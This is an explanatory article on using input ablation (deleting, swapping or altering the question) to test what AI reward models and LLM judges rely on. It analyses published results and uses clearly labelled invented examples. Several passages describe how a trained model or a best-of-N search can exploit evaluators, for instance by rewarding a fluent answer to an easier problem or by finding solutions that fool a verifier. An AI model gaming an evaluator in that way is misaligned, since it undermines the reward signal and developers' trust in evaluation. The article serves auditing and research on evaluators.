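# When removing parts of the input shows what an AI evaluator depends on

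## AI evaluators and the question of what they rely on

An AI evaluator is a model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. When human grading is too slow or too expensive, developers use evaluators to supply the reward signal while training a language model, and to pick the best of several answers after training. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, also describes using them to revise an answer once the model has produced it. Besides the answer, an evaluator's input normally includes the question, and it may include a reference answer or a list of grading criteria. The score alone does not show which of these parts it depends on. A popular way to find out is to delete one part and see how the score changes, a procedure called input ablation. The procedure takes minutes to run, but its results are much harder to interpret than they look.

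### Three kinds of evaluator

A reward model is a model trained to give a numerical score to a response, given the question. For mathematics the idea goes back to Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, who sampled 100 solutions to each of several thousand grade-school problems, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained a "verifier" on the labels. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, write the quantity that such a model should estimate as

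$$r_*(x,y) = P(y \text{ is correct} \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the question and $y$ the solution. The trained model $r_\theta$ approximates it. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy, which for one example with label $z$ (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) is $-[z\log r_\theta(x,y) + (1-z)\log(1-r_\theta(x,y))]$, so a confident wrong score costs far more than a hesitant one. The recipe has lasted: *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) trains a small verifier with the same loss, on 16 sampled answers per question. It also has a known flaw, which Cobbe and colleagues pointed out at the start. A solution that blunders its way to the right final answer gets the label "correct".

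The "given $x$" in the formula matters because "six cookies" can be right or wrong only as an answer to a question.

Many tasks have no answer key, and there developers train on comparisons instead. People see two responses to the same question and choose the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats as the standard form of reward model, turns the two scores into a probability of preference:

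$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

In a Bradley-Terry model, scores of 3 and 1 give a probability of about 0.88 that the first response wins, and so do scores of 103 and 101, because only the difference counts. Since both responses in a training pair answer the same question, training also doesn't determine the constant added to all of a question's scores, which can vary from one question to the next. If deleting the question lowers the scores of all its responses by the same two points, no preference has changed, and the two points may mean nothing. It therefore makes sense for an audit of a Bradley-Terry model to track the gap between two responses. A score trained as a probability of correctness can be interpreted on its own.

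A process reward model scores each step of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps and trained a model to predict, after the last token of each step, whether the step was correct. (A token is the unit of text a language model processes, roughly a word or part of one.) Usually, as in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a special marker follows each step, and the model gives its score there. The score at step $t$ depends only on the question and steps 1 to $t$, so deleting the last step cannot change earlier scores, but deleting the question can change all of them.

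Systems differ in what these scores mean and in how they combine them into one score for the whole solution. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) treats the score as the probability that the step is correct, and notes that other work treats it as the probability that the solution, continued from this point, will end in the right answer. Labels for the second meaning can be generated by a machine. Li and colleagues use data in which a model continued each partial solution 16 times, with a count of how many attempts succeeded. To combine the step scores, Lightman and colleagues multiply them, the ordinary process reward model that Li and colleagues use as a baseline averages them, and Xu and colleagues take the last one. The choice of method also affects audits. If three steps score 0.98, 0.97 and 0.95, their product is 0.90. Deleting the middle step and leaving the other two scores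 unchanged raises the product to 0.93, because there is one fewer factor.

The third kind of evaluator is the judge, a general language model prompted to rate or compare outputs using criteria the developer has written in words. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt in which the judge receives a user's question and two assistants' answers, then gives a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. In the prompt from *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026), the judge receives a question and one response, and is told to work out the correct answer independently before answering YES or NO. *IRPM* (2026) supplies a rubric that includes whether the response addresses the user's core question. These instructions show what the developer wanted, but measurement is needed to establish whether the verdict depends on comparing the response with the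 question.

Reference answers also make it harder to tell what a judge relies on. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), the judge receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and gives a reward of 1 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise. This judge could ignore the question and just match the response to the reference, and it would still grade answers to most factual questions well.

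### Why reliance on the question matters

An evaluator that checks whether a solution is internally consistent, but never checks it against the question, may look excellent on everyday material, because most solutions that language models write do address the question they were given. It becomes unreliable when someone tries to fool it with a consistent solution to a different question.

If an evaluator used in training rewards a fluent, tidy answer to an easier problem as much as an answer to the problem posed, the reward does not discourage the model from substituting the easier problem. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* warns of a closely related failure, in which a weak judge passes long but incorrect responses and so misleads the model in training. Evaluators are also used to select answers, usually through best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the one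 the evaluator scores highest. Because all N candidates respond to the same question, an evaluator that ignores the question can still weed out bad arithmetic, but it cannot weed out an answer that is based on a misreading of the question and has no calculation errors.

Cobbe and colleagues found early signs that evaluators take shortcuts. Their small verifier still worked well on a large generator's output, and they suspected that it often relied on fairly coarse heuristics. Selection improved as they sampled up to 400 solutions per problem and then got worse, which they attributed to the search finding solutions that fool the verifier. Neither observation shows that the verifier neglects the question in particular. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) address this more directly in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. They argue that reward models overfit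 to cues unrelated to the prompt, such as length and an agreeable tone, and they add a training signal based on how well the prompt can be reconstructed from the response. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 83.22% to 86.83%. This fits the idea that ordinary training leaves the question underused, but it is indirect evidence about what the old model was doing.

Ablation seems to provide more direct evidence. Xu and colleagues deleted the question from the input of several mathematical reward models and found that the scores barely changed. How much this proves depends on some distinctions that are best explained with a small example.

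### One problem, three steps

Cobbe and colleagues give a problem that goes roughly like this. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? The solution has three steps:

1. Beth bakes 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies.
2. There are 12 in a dozen, so that makes 8 × 12 = 96 cookies.
3. Split among 16 people, that is 96 / 16 = 6 cookies each.

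Call the question $x$ and the solution $y$. An input ablation removes or neutralises a part of the input, say the question, to see how the output changes. Something always stands where the part used to be, even if it is only an empty field, and the choice of this replacement turns out to matter. The deletion effect of the question is

$$r_\theta(x,y) - r_\theta(\varnothing,y),$$

the score on the full input minus the score with the question deleted. If the auditor puts in a question $x'$ from another example, perhaps one about Mrs. Lim's milk sales, the result is the swap effect, $r_\theta(x,y) - r_\theta(x',y)$. Both definitions work for steps as well. One can delete step 2, or exchange it for a step from a different solution. A third option is to change "16 people" to "8 people" in the question and leave every other word alone. That makes a counterfactual input, one altered in a single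 chosen respect. The right answer is now 12, and a solution that was correct has become wrong without a character of it changing.

Now look at how much of the question the solution repeats. The four batches, the two dozen and the 16 people are all there. This is redundancy, the same information appearing in more than one part of the input, and it means that even a perfect evaluator might show almost no deletion effect. With the question gone, the best it could do is to average over the questions that might have led to this solution:

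$$P(y \text{ is correct} \mid y) = \sum_{x} P(x \mid y)\,P(y \text{ is correct} \mid x, y).$$

If solutions seldom misquote their questions, nearly all the weight for the cookie solution falls on questions with four batches, two dozen and 16 people, so the average is close to the original score. The only information missing from the solution is whether the question actually gave the number of people as 16.

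Deletion also changes the kind of input the evaluator receives. For a model trained on pairs of questions and solutions, a solution with no question is off-distribution, meaning that inputs of its kind were absent or very rare in training. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates the problem with a classifier trained on single words to tell positive from negative sentiment. If the word is replaced with a mask token, a placeholder that never occurred in training, the classifier still produces a prediction, but that prediction comes largely from the model's starting point and the settings of the training run rather than from any training example.

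The auditor wants to measure reliance, which is how much the score changes, on the kind of inputs the evaluator normally receives, when a part carries different information. In the cookie case, this is the difference in score between a solution that used the question's number of people and one that got the number wrong. Three imaginary evaluators, with invented scores for the cookie solution, show how much reliance can differ from the deletion effect.

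| Input | Compares solution with question | Checks arithmetic only | Checks arithmetic only, marks down a blank question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full input | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Question deleted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Question exchanged for the milk problem | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "16 people" changed to "8 people" | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The evaluator that compares the solution with the question has a deletion effect of zero, because it uses the numbers in the solution when the question is missing. The only evaluator with a large deletion effect, 0.55, ignores the question's content. Anyone who ranked the three evaluators by deletion effect would therefore trust the wrong one. Real evaluators surely don't fit these types so neatly, and swaps have their own problems, but a deletion effect alone can't rule out such cases.

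### Three questions that audits run together

"The question doesn't matter to this evaluator" can mean at least three things. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) argue in *Null importance* that, across machine learning, "importance" covers several notions of relevance, each with its own definition of an irrelevant feature, and that a method that tests one may not provide any information about another.

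The question *Does this model's score change under this edit?* can be answered by running the evaluator with and without the edit and subtracting one score from the other. Hase and colleagues insist that, for a single trained model, the edit must have caused any difference because nothing else changed. The result is a fact about the model and one particular edit, and the table shows how little may follow from it. The nearest notion in Raskutti and colleagues is functional relevance, which defines a feature as irrelevant only if changing it never changes the output for any possible input. That definition treats common and bizarre inputs alike.

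Whether the remaining input predicts the correct label is a question about the data, and one can answer it without running the evaluator under audit. In the notation of Raskutti and colleagues, let $R^*$ be the lowest expected error that any model of a given class can reach with the full input, and $R^*_{-j}$ the lowest it can reach without part $j$. If $R^*_{-j} - R^* = 0$, the part adds nothing to prediction for that class of model. This can happen simply because the rest of the input repeats the part's information. If solutions almost always quote their questions correctly, a model given only solutions will predict correctness nearly as well as one given the full input.

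*Does the model use the deleted part in ordinary operation?* This is the question about reliance. Like the first question, it is about the evaluator, but it concerns the inputs the evaluator normally receives.

People easily treat an answer to the second question as an answer to the third, and there is a well-documented case in research on natural language inference. In this task, a model sees a premise and a hypothesis and must say whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers had found that models trained on the hypothesis alone did far better than they should, and many concluded that models trained on both sentences were ignoring the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested that conclusion in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. On SNLI, a large dataset for the task, their hypothesis-only model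 reached 70% accuracy and their full-input model 91%. They then took examples that a simpler model could get right, often from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote the premises by hand so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. A model that ignored the premise would have kept its old answer. The full-input model got between 76% and 90% of the edited examples right for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% for the sixth, from neutral to entailment.

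So the models did use the premise, though unevenly. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) repeated the test on more tasks and datasets, but found that models trained on full inputs may still rely mainly on one part, depending on the task and the data. The two studies differ on how often models neglect part of their input. Both conclude that the accuracy of a model trained on partial input cannot show whether a full-input model does so, and that one has to change the information and observe how the full-input model responds.

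The aim throughout is to answer the third question. A developer who is about to train against an evaluator, or use it to choose among a thousand answers, needs to know whether it will give a low score to a solution to the wrong problem. The score on a blank question matters only if it helps answer that. The need is pressing because the usual safeguard has the same weakness. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that the test is circular when one judge supplies the training reward and another from the same family grades the finished model. If neither judge compares the answer with the question, the final grade will look fine even when the model solves the wrong problem.

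## Deleting the question from mathematical reward models

In February 2025, Xu and colleagues at Salesforce AI Research published a direct test of whether mathematical reward models need the question. They deleted the question, replaced it with another or changed its numbers, and for comparison they deleted parts of the solution. They concluded that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent and that "the role of explicit problem comprehension in reward assignment is overstated", but some of their results count against this.

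### The models and the edits

Two of the four reward models are process reward models from Skywork's o1-Open-PRM series, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The other two come from the RLHFlow project and build on Llama 3.1 8B. One is a process reward model, and the other is an outcome reward model, which gives a single score to the finished solution.

The problems came from five collections. GSM8K is the grade-school set that includes the problem about Beth's cookies, and MATH500 has 500 competition problems. OlympiadBench is harder, GaoKao-2023-En draws on the Chinese university entrance exam, and Minerva Math covers university-level science and mathematics. Models from the Qwen 2.5 Math and Llama 3.2 families wrote the solutions. To analyze score changes, the researchers sampled 32 solutions to each question.

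They deleted either the question, the first half of the steps, the last half of the steps, or every step, which left only the boxed final answer of the solution. In the cookie example, deleting every step would leave the evaluator with Beth's question and a bare 6. Two other edits paired the solution with the wrong question. Question shuffling swapped the original question for one from another example. Number modification replaced the numbers in the original question with random values, so Beth might bake nine batches for 31 people while the solution still multiplied 4 by 2.

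### Score changes and rankings

For each edited input, Xu and colleagues computed $|r - r^*|$, the absolute difference between the original score $r$ and the score $r^*$ after the edit. They plotted the distribution of these differences for the 1.5B Skywork model, with solutions written by a 1.5B Qwen model. Deleting the question generally changed the score least. Deleting the last half of the steps often changed it more than deleting the first half, and leaving only the final answer changed it most, particularly on MATH500 and OlympiadBench.

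Giving the reward models a wrong question changed their scores more than removing the question. Shuffling had a moderate effect, most clearly on GSM8K. Changing the numbers had the largest effect of the three question edits, again especially on GSM8K.

If an evaluator compares solutions with questions, changing the question should greatly affect its scores on GSM8K. A correct solution becomes wrong, so its score should drop from near 1 to near 0, while a solution that was already wrong should stay near 0. The average change should therefore roughly equal the share of solutions that were correct, which is much higher on easy problems. The 7B Qwen model, for instance, solves 95.7% of GSM8K but only 41.2% of OlympiadBench.

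It is odder that randomizing the question's numbers changed the score more than replacing the whole question, since both normally make the solution wrong. Perhaps the small Skywork model is better at detecting a specific mismatch, such as nine batches in the question and 4 × 2 in the solution, than at detecting that a solution about cookies doesn't answer a question about milk. We can't tell from the plots, partly because they show only the absolute difference in score, not whether it rose or fell.

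A small average change in score after deletion would be weak evidence that an evaluator ignores the question, because it needs the question most for a small minority of solutions. Suppose that 30 solutions in 1,000 misread the question and then calculate without error, and that an evaluator compares every solution with its question. With the question present, it gives those 30 a score of 0.05. Without the question, it can't detect the misreading, so it gives them 0.95, and the other 970 scores don't change. The average change is 30 × 0.90 / 1,000 = 0.027, even though the evaluator caught every misreading when it had the question. A plot of all 1,000 changes would show those 30 only as a thin tail.

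Developers often use these scores to rank candidates, so Xu and colleagues also measured Spearman's rank correlation between the scores before and after each edit. It is 1 when the edit leaves the order unchanged and −1 when it reverses the order. They sampled 4, 8, 16 or 32 solutions per question from the 7B Qwen model, on MATH500 and OlympiadBench, and again scored them with the 1.5B Skywork model. Deleting the question gave the highest correlation at every sample size. Deleting the first half of the steps gave a much lower correlation, and shuffling the questions also changed the order noticeably.

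The correlation after deleting the question rose with $N$, which the paper interprets as rankings becoming more consistent in larger sets. Some of that rise would probably appear anyway, because small samples tend to understate a rank correlation. If the scores before and after the edit were jointly normal with a true rank correlation of 0.8, the average measured correlation over many questions would be about 0.68 with four candidates and 0.78 with 32. Rank correlation also gives no extra weight to the top place. With four candidates, swapping the top two gives a correlation of 0.8, and so does swapping the bottom two, but only the first swap changes which answer best-of-N picks.

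### The cost in best-of-N

Best-of-N is closest to what a developer cares about. The evaluator scores $N$ candidates using the edited input, and the researchers check whether the top-scoring candidate correctly answers the original question. With solutions from the 7B Qwen model, the 1.5B Skywork evaluator and $N = 16$, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 66.5% with the full input and 66.1% without the question.

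A loss of 0.4 points looks negligible. But the generator reached 64.4% with no selection at all, so even a useless evaluator would have cost only about two points. It is more informative to ask how much of the gain from selection survives the edit:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{A_{\text{edited}} - A_0}{A_{\text{full}} - A_0},$$

where $A_0$ is the accuracy without selection, $A_{\text{full}}$ the accuracy when the evaluator has the full input, and $A_{\text{edited}}$ the accuracy when it has the edited input. For the figures above, this gives 1.7 / 2.1, or 81%. A share of 0% means that selection no longer helps, and a negative share means that the picks are worse than the generator's unselected answers. The table gives average accuracy for all four evaluators at the largest $N$ tested, with the share kept in brackets.

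| Evaluator | No selection | Full input | Question deleted | First half of steps deleted | Last half of steps deleted | Question exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, N = 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 (81%) | 65.5 (52%) | 64.6 (10%) | 65.4 (48%) |
| Skywork 7B, N = 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 (93%) | 66.4 (67%) | 65.5 (37%) | 64.5 (3%) |
| Llama outcome model, N = 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 (71%) | 32.2 (71%) | 32.6 (75%) | 24.0 (−8%) |
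| Llama process model, N = 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 (77%) | 30.8 (73%) | 29.7 (60%) | 23.2 (−20%) |

Two entries for the 7B Skywork model, 65.5 and 64.5, are averages recalculated from the paper's scores on the individual benchmarks. The paper prints these averages as 64.5 and 64.7, which do not match those scores.

The question looks dispensable in the Skywork rows, at least compared with the steps, but less so for the Llama outcome model. That model's candidates come from a weak generator with 1 billion parameters, and selection raises accuracy by 10.4 points, so the effects are easier to measure. Deleting the question reduces that gain by 3.0 points, the same as deleting the first half of the steps, while deleting the last half reduces it by 2.6. On GSM8K alone, deleting the question lowers accuracy from 74.7% to 68.6%. Xu and colleagues describe the loss for the Llama models as minor, but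 the loss from deleting either half of the steps is no larger, so it would count as minor too.

The generator may explain part of the difference. The 1B Llama model solves 54% of GSM8K unaided and probably misreads questions more often than the 7B Qwen model, so more of its candidates contain errors that can only be found by checking the question. The evaluators could also be the reason, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations because it always pairs Qwen solutions with Skywork evaluators and Llama solutions with Llama evaluators.

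The Skywork percentages are also very imprecise, because selection adds only two or three points to the Qwen model's accuracy at $N = 16$, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. For the 1.5B evaluator, the share kept without the question is 50% at $N = 4$, 89% at $N = 8$ and 81% at $N = 16$. At $N = 16$, deleting the question raises accuracy on MATH500 from 85.4% to 86.0%, a difference of three problems out of 500. Most of the loss comes from Minerva Math, where the net loss is four problems out of 272. If the picks with and without the question differed in correctness on 25 of the MATH500 problems, chance alone would typically shift the difference by about five problems, or one point, which is nearly half of what selection adds on that benchmark. The Llama outcome model is steadier, with a share of 71% at both $N = 4$ and $N = 8$.

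The baselines add further uncertainty because the paper reports the sampling settings for best-of-N but not for the single answers that scored 64.4 and 24.8. If those answers were the model's most likely outputs, a random pick from the more varied best-of-N samples might score lower. The small negative shares in the last column would then mean only that the evaluator was picking roughly at random.

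### Does the evaluator ignore the question?

If an evaluator ignored the question, its score would depend only on the solution, so $r_\theta(x,y) = g(y)$. Exchanging the question or altering its numbers would then leave the score unchanged. The last column of the table rules this out for at least three of the four models, because exchanging the question removes essentially all of the gain from selection.

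A good evaluator should produce that collapse. Given the milk problem and 16 solutions about cookies, it should score them all near zero, since none answers the question. The order of those scores would contain little information about which solution solved the cookie problem correctly, so choosing the highest would be close to choosing at random.

The 1.5B Skywork model is the exception. It keeps 48% of its gain under the wrong question, so it may still be rewarding sound arithmetic that doesn't answer the question. The paper warns about this behaviour, although the evidence here is a single point of accuracy. This model is also the only evaluator in the score-change plots and the rank correlations, so the results that most suggest evaluators ignore the question come from the model most likely to do so.

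Xu and colleagues saw that shuffling does damage, and they take it as further evidence that reward models check for consistency. But they use "consistency" for two different things. One is whether a solution agrees with itself, and an evaluator that checks only this will give the solution the same score under every question. The other is whether the solution agrees with the question, for example whether the four batches in the solution are the four batches in the question. An evaluator that checks this is using the question, and for a word problem this is a large part of what comprehension requires. The swap results are evidence for the second kind of checking, and they are hard to reconcile with the claim that the question matters little.

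At least three explanations fit a small deletion effect together with a large swap effect.

The solution may restate the problem, letting the evaluator recover from the steps most of what it would have taken from the question. Lu and colleagues offer some indirect support for this. They trained a decoder to recover a prompt's intent from the response alone and tested it on 300 pairs of responses, a third of them mathematical. The recovered intent matched the real prompt more closely for the better response in only about half the pairs, which is no better than chance. So worse responses seem to reveal their prompts about as well as better ones do. If this holds for mathematical solutions, an evaluator could check the arithmetic in both right and wrong solutions without the question.

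Another possibility is that the evaluator treats a blank as no evidence of a mismatch. Its score might behave like

$$r_\theta(x,y) = s(y) - c\,m(x,y),$$

where $s(y)$ measures the quality of the solution by itself, $m(x,y)$ is 1 if the solution clashes with the question and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the size of the penalty. Because a blank cannot clash with anything, deleting the right question changes nothing, while exchanging it for the milk problem costs the full $c$.

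Alternatively, the evaluator may compare the solution with the question when there is one and rely on the arithmetic when there isn't. A teacher who received answers without the exam paper would do much the same, which wouldn't mean that the teacher normally ignores the questions.

Edits that Xu and colleagues did not try could test some of these explanations. If the early steps stand in for the question, deleting both should cause a larger loss than the two separate deletions combined. The Llama outcome model loses 3.0 points from each deletion alone, so a joint loss well above 6 points would suggest redundancy. The penalty and the fallback are harder to distinguish from a model's outputs, because they can produce the same scores for every edit in the paper. A blank question is also an unusual input for a model trained on pairs of questions and solutions, so part of the result may come from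 how each model happens to handle it.

The data support the narrower claim that, for solutions of this kind, these evaluators keep roughly 70% to 90% of the gain from selection when the question is removed, though the margin of error is wide for the Skywork models. This result depends on the solutions as much as on the evaluators. The experiments are less informative about the error that should worry a developer most, a fluent solution to a misread question, because the paper does not report results for such solutions separately. Number modification is the closest test, and the evaluators' strong reaction to it is mildly encouraging. The paper also suggests that reward models may be better at ranking responses than at verifying logical validity, but this remains a conjecture because none of the edits inserted a logical error into an otherwise complete solution.

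All four evaluators are small, and larger ones may compare question and solution more reliably. The two Skywork models offer weak evidence of this. When given a wrong question, the 1.5B model kept 48% of its gain and the 7B model kept 3%, but the gains were small and two models aren't enough to establish a trend.

### Related tests on general preference data

Two later studies tested related ideas on everyday requests rather than mathematics. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a public reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, on two of the preference datasets used to train it. For each pair of responses, they compared the gap between their scores under the correct prompt with the gap under prompts drawn at random from the dataset. The gaps under random prompts stayed centred near the original values.

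Mao and colleagues attribute this to how Bradley-Terry models learn. Different training examples typically contain different pairs of responses, so the same pair rarely appears with a second prompt that would reverse the preference. The model can reduce its loss by widening the gap between their rewards using the responses alone, and training seldom discourages this.

The gap between the two responses' scores would stay the same even if a wrong prompt lowered both scores by seven points, because subtracting one score from the other cancels any change they share. A model that uses the prompt could therefore produce this result, although evidence from swapping prompts seems like a better sign of neglect than a small effect from deleting them.

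Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much the scores themselves change when a response is paired with the wrong prompt. They used six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to rescore responses from HelpSteer2, a collection of answers with human ratings, under four random wrong prompts each. Average scores fell by 1.09 to 3.65 standard deviations, depending on the model, with narrow confidence intervals. Between 88% and 99% of responses scored higher under their own prompt than under all four wrong ones, compared with 20% expected by chance.

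The two findings are compatible, since a reward model may score every response lower when the prompt is wrong and still prefer the same one. Only the preference matters for best-of-N, so the stable gaps remain a concern. For most of the mathematical evaluators, however, a wrong question also destroyed the useful part of the ranking, possibly because sixteen solutions to one mathematical problem differ mainly in whether they are right, while two answers to an everyday request often differ in length, tone or care, which an evaluator can judge without the prompt.

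Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also ran something close to a deletion test, in which they replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, such as "Please respond.", or with nothing. The size of the effect depended on the measure. Under the original prompts, responses to the same prompt tend to get similar scores, and substantial clustering remained for every evaluator when one fixed instruction replaced the prompts. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which served as a judge, the share of score variation that lies between prompts fell only from 0.46 to 0.45 on HelpSteer2, so by this measure alone, the prompt would seem hardly to matter.

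But on the older HelpSteer data, the generic instruction reduced the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating from between 0.40 and 0.58 across models to between −0.03 and 0.15. The scores still clustered by prompt, but they carried almost no information about which prompts had received good answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski caution that the generic instruction may itself shift the input distribution, so some of the drop may be due to the unusual input rather than the missing information.

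## How deletion mixes reliance with distribution shift

Suppose an auditor tries two evaluators on the cookie solution. Checker compares the solution with the question, but when the question field is empty, it scores the solution as though the two matched. Skimmer is the type described earlier, which ignores the question's content but gives a lower score when the field is empty. The scores below are invented for illustration.

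| Evaluator | Full input | Question deleted | Question exchanged | Deletion effect | Swap effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Skimmer | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0 |

Deletion again ranks the wrong evaluator first, this time because of how Checker handles an empty field. Redundancy isn't the cause, since Checker's deletion effect would be just as small if the solution repeated nothing from the question.

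Adding and subtracting the score under the exchanged question $x'$ splits the deletion effect in two:

$$\underbrace{r_\theta(x,y)-r_\theta(\varnothing,y)}_{\text{deletion effect}}=\underbrace{r_\theta(x,y)-r_\theta(x',y)}_{\text{swap effect}}+\underbrace{r_\theta(x',y)-r_\theta(\varnothing,y)}_{\text{wrong question versus blank}}$$

For Checker this gives 0.05 = 0.90 − 0.85, and for Skimmer 0.40 = 0 + 0.40. Deletion alone gives only the sum. The last term, the reaction to a blank, can be negative and hide reliance, as with Checker, or positive and imitate it, as with Skimmer.

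### Lost information or a strange input

The worry began in image classification, where researchers often test whether a method has picked out the important pixels by blanking those pixels and measuring how far the classifier's accuracy drops. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that the blanked images come from a different distribution than the training images. Accuracy might fall because the pixels were informative, or because the classifier had not been trained on such images.

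"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" shows how large the effect of distribution shift can be. It tested ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifier got 76.68% of normal images right. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5%. New copies of the network, trained on images degraded in the same way, reached 63.53%, so the remaining tenth of the pixels held most of the information the task needs. At most about 13 of the 76 percentage points lost were due to the removal of information this kind of network needed. The rest were lost because the original network was unfamiliar with degraded images.

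Hooker and colleagues conclude that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned in training to treat it that way. This also applies to an empty question field. It looks neutral to the auditor, but Checker treats it as a match and Skimmer treats it as a fault.

A strange replacement can also interfere with how a model uses the rest of the input. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a classifier that correctly finds a brain tumour in a scan, then switches to "healthy" when someone masks parts that do not contain the tumour. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out parts of an image skews predictions toward unrelated classes and hinders the model's use of what remains visible. If a blank question did this to an evaluator, a lower score might mean that the evaluator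 had become worse at checking the arithmetic, whether or not it compares the solution with the question.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that assign importance to parts of an input, still gives this confound as the reason for retraining the model after removal.

### The reply that nothing is ambiguous

This argument is hard to reconcile with Hase and colleagues' point that, for one trained model, the edit must have caused the drop. They add that asking what the model would have done if blanks had been familiar means asking about a different model with different training data.

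In an artificial dataset from Hooker and colleagues, only four of 16 features carry any signal about the label, and the other twelve contain noise. Deleting the twelve first quickly damages a fitted linear model, while a model retrained without them loses no accuracy until the informative features are deleted too. The noise in the twelve also contaminates the informative four, so a least-squares model will use the twelve to estimate the noise and subtract it. Hooker and colleagues count the early damage as a failure of the deletion test, but it reflects the fitted model's actual dependence on the twelve, even though the model could have learned to do without them.

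Hase and colleagues' own concern is that people misunderstand the result. They borrow the term "socially misaligned" for an explanation that conveys a different kind of information than its audience expects. People who hear that a feature is important expect to learn how the model came to treat it as evidence, which should depend on the training data. But the model's response to an unfamiliar input, such as the mask token in their sentiment example, depends largely on random starting weights and technical settings. If they are right, two copies of one evaluator, trained on the same data with different random seeds, could agree on every ordinary solution but disagree when parts are blanked out, and an auditor would then wrongly report that the copies rely on different things.

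This version suits an audit better than the original, because the auditor has one fixed evaluator and does not care how a retrained one would behave. But it tests whether the model learned its response to a blank, when the auditor needs to know whether that response is evidence about the response to real questions. Suppose a database error had stripped the questions from a few hundred of Skimmer's training examples, and annotators had marked all of those examples as incorrect. Skimmer would then have learned from data to mark down blanks, and blanks would no longer be off-distribution. Its deletion effect would still be 0.40, and it would still make no use of the question's content.

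A deletion effect need not reflect how a model behaves on realistic inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) compares a model with an altered copy that gives the same output on every realistic input and zero on all others. Nobody could tell the two apart in use, so the paper argues that a model should be characterised mainly by its behaviour on realistic inputs. If a programmer changed Checker's score for a blank question from 0.90 to 0, the effect of deleting the question would rise from 0.05 to 0.95, but every real solution would keep its old score.

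However, requiring realistic inputs can hide reliance. The cookie solution quotes all the numbers, so if the question were replaced only with questions that fit the solution, nearly every replacement would match and even Checker would show almost no effect. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue on causal grounds for doing the opposite and drawing the replacement from the feature's overall distribution, regardless of the rest of the input. For the cookie solution, that could be any question in the dataset, including the one about milk. Such a pairing is also unusual, but unlike an empty field, it is an example of the error that a developer wants the evaluator to catch.

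### Five ways to fill a gap

If the replacement affects the result, changing it should change the result even when the same information is missing. Hase and colleagues tested this with two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They trained each with ten random seeds on SNLI and on SST-2, a task of labelling film-review sentences as positive or negative. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from test examples in five ways. Each method removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy comes from what replaced them.

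| Method | What happens to the removed tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | The model cannot attend to them, and the others keep their positions | Among the best two |
| Mask token | A placeholder takes the place of each | Among the best two |
| Slicing out | They disappear and the text closes up | Up to 4.72 points below the attention mask (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Zero vector | A row of zeros replaces the numbers that encode each token | Up to 10.45 points below the mask token (BERT, SST-2) |
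| Filling in | BERT proposes plausible tokens, and the classifier's predictions are averaged over ten samples | Often more than 10 points below the best |

For BERT, the best method beat the third-best by up to 1.61 points on SNLI and 2.42 on SST-2. For RoBERTa, the largest margins were 5.48 and 4.72 points. All four margins were statistically significant, but they nearly vanished in models that had also trained on inputs with gaps, which suggests that unfamiliarity with such inputs caused most of the difference. An audit that tries only one replacement cannot detect an effect of this size.

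The ranking may not carry over to evaluators. Removing random words leaves gaps in sentences, whereas deleting the question leaves the solution intact. BERT and RoBERTa also learned to predict masked words before they learned the two tasks, so they had already been trained on the mask token. Many reward models are built on Llama and Qwen models, which learned by predicting the next token and have no equivalent of the mask token.

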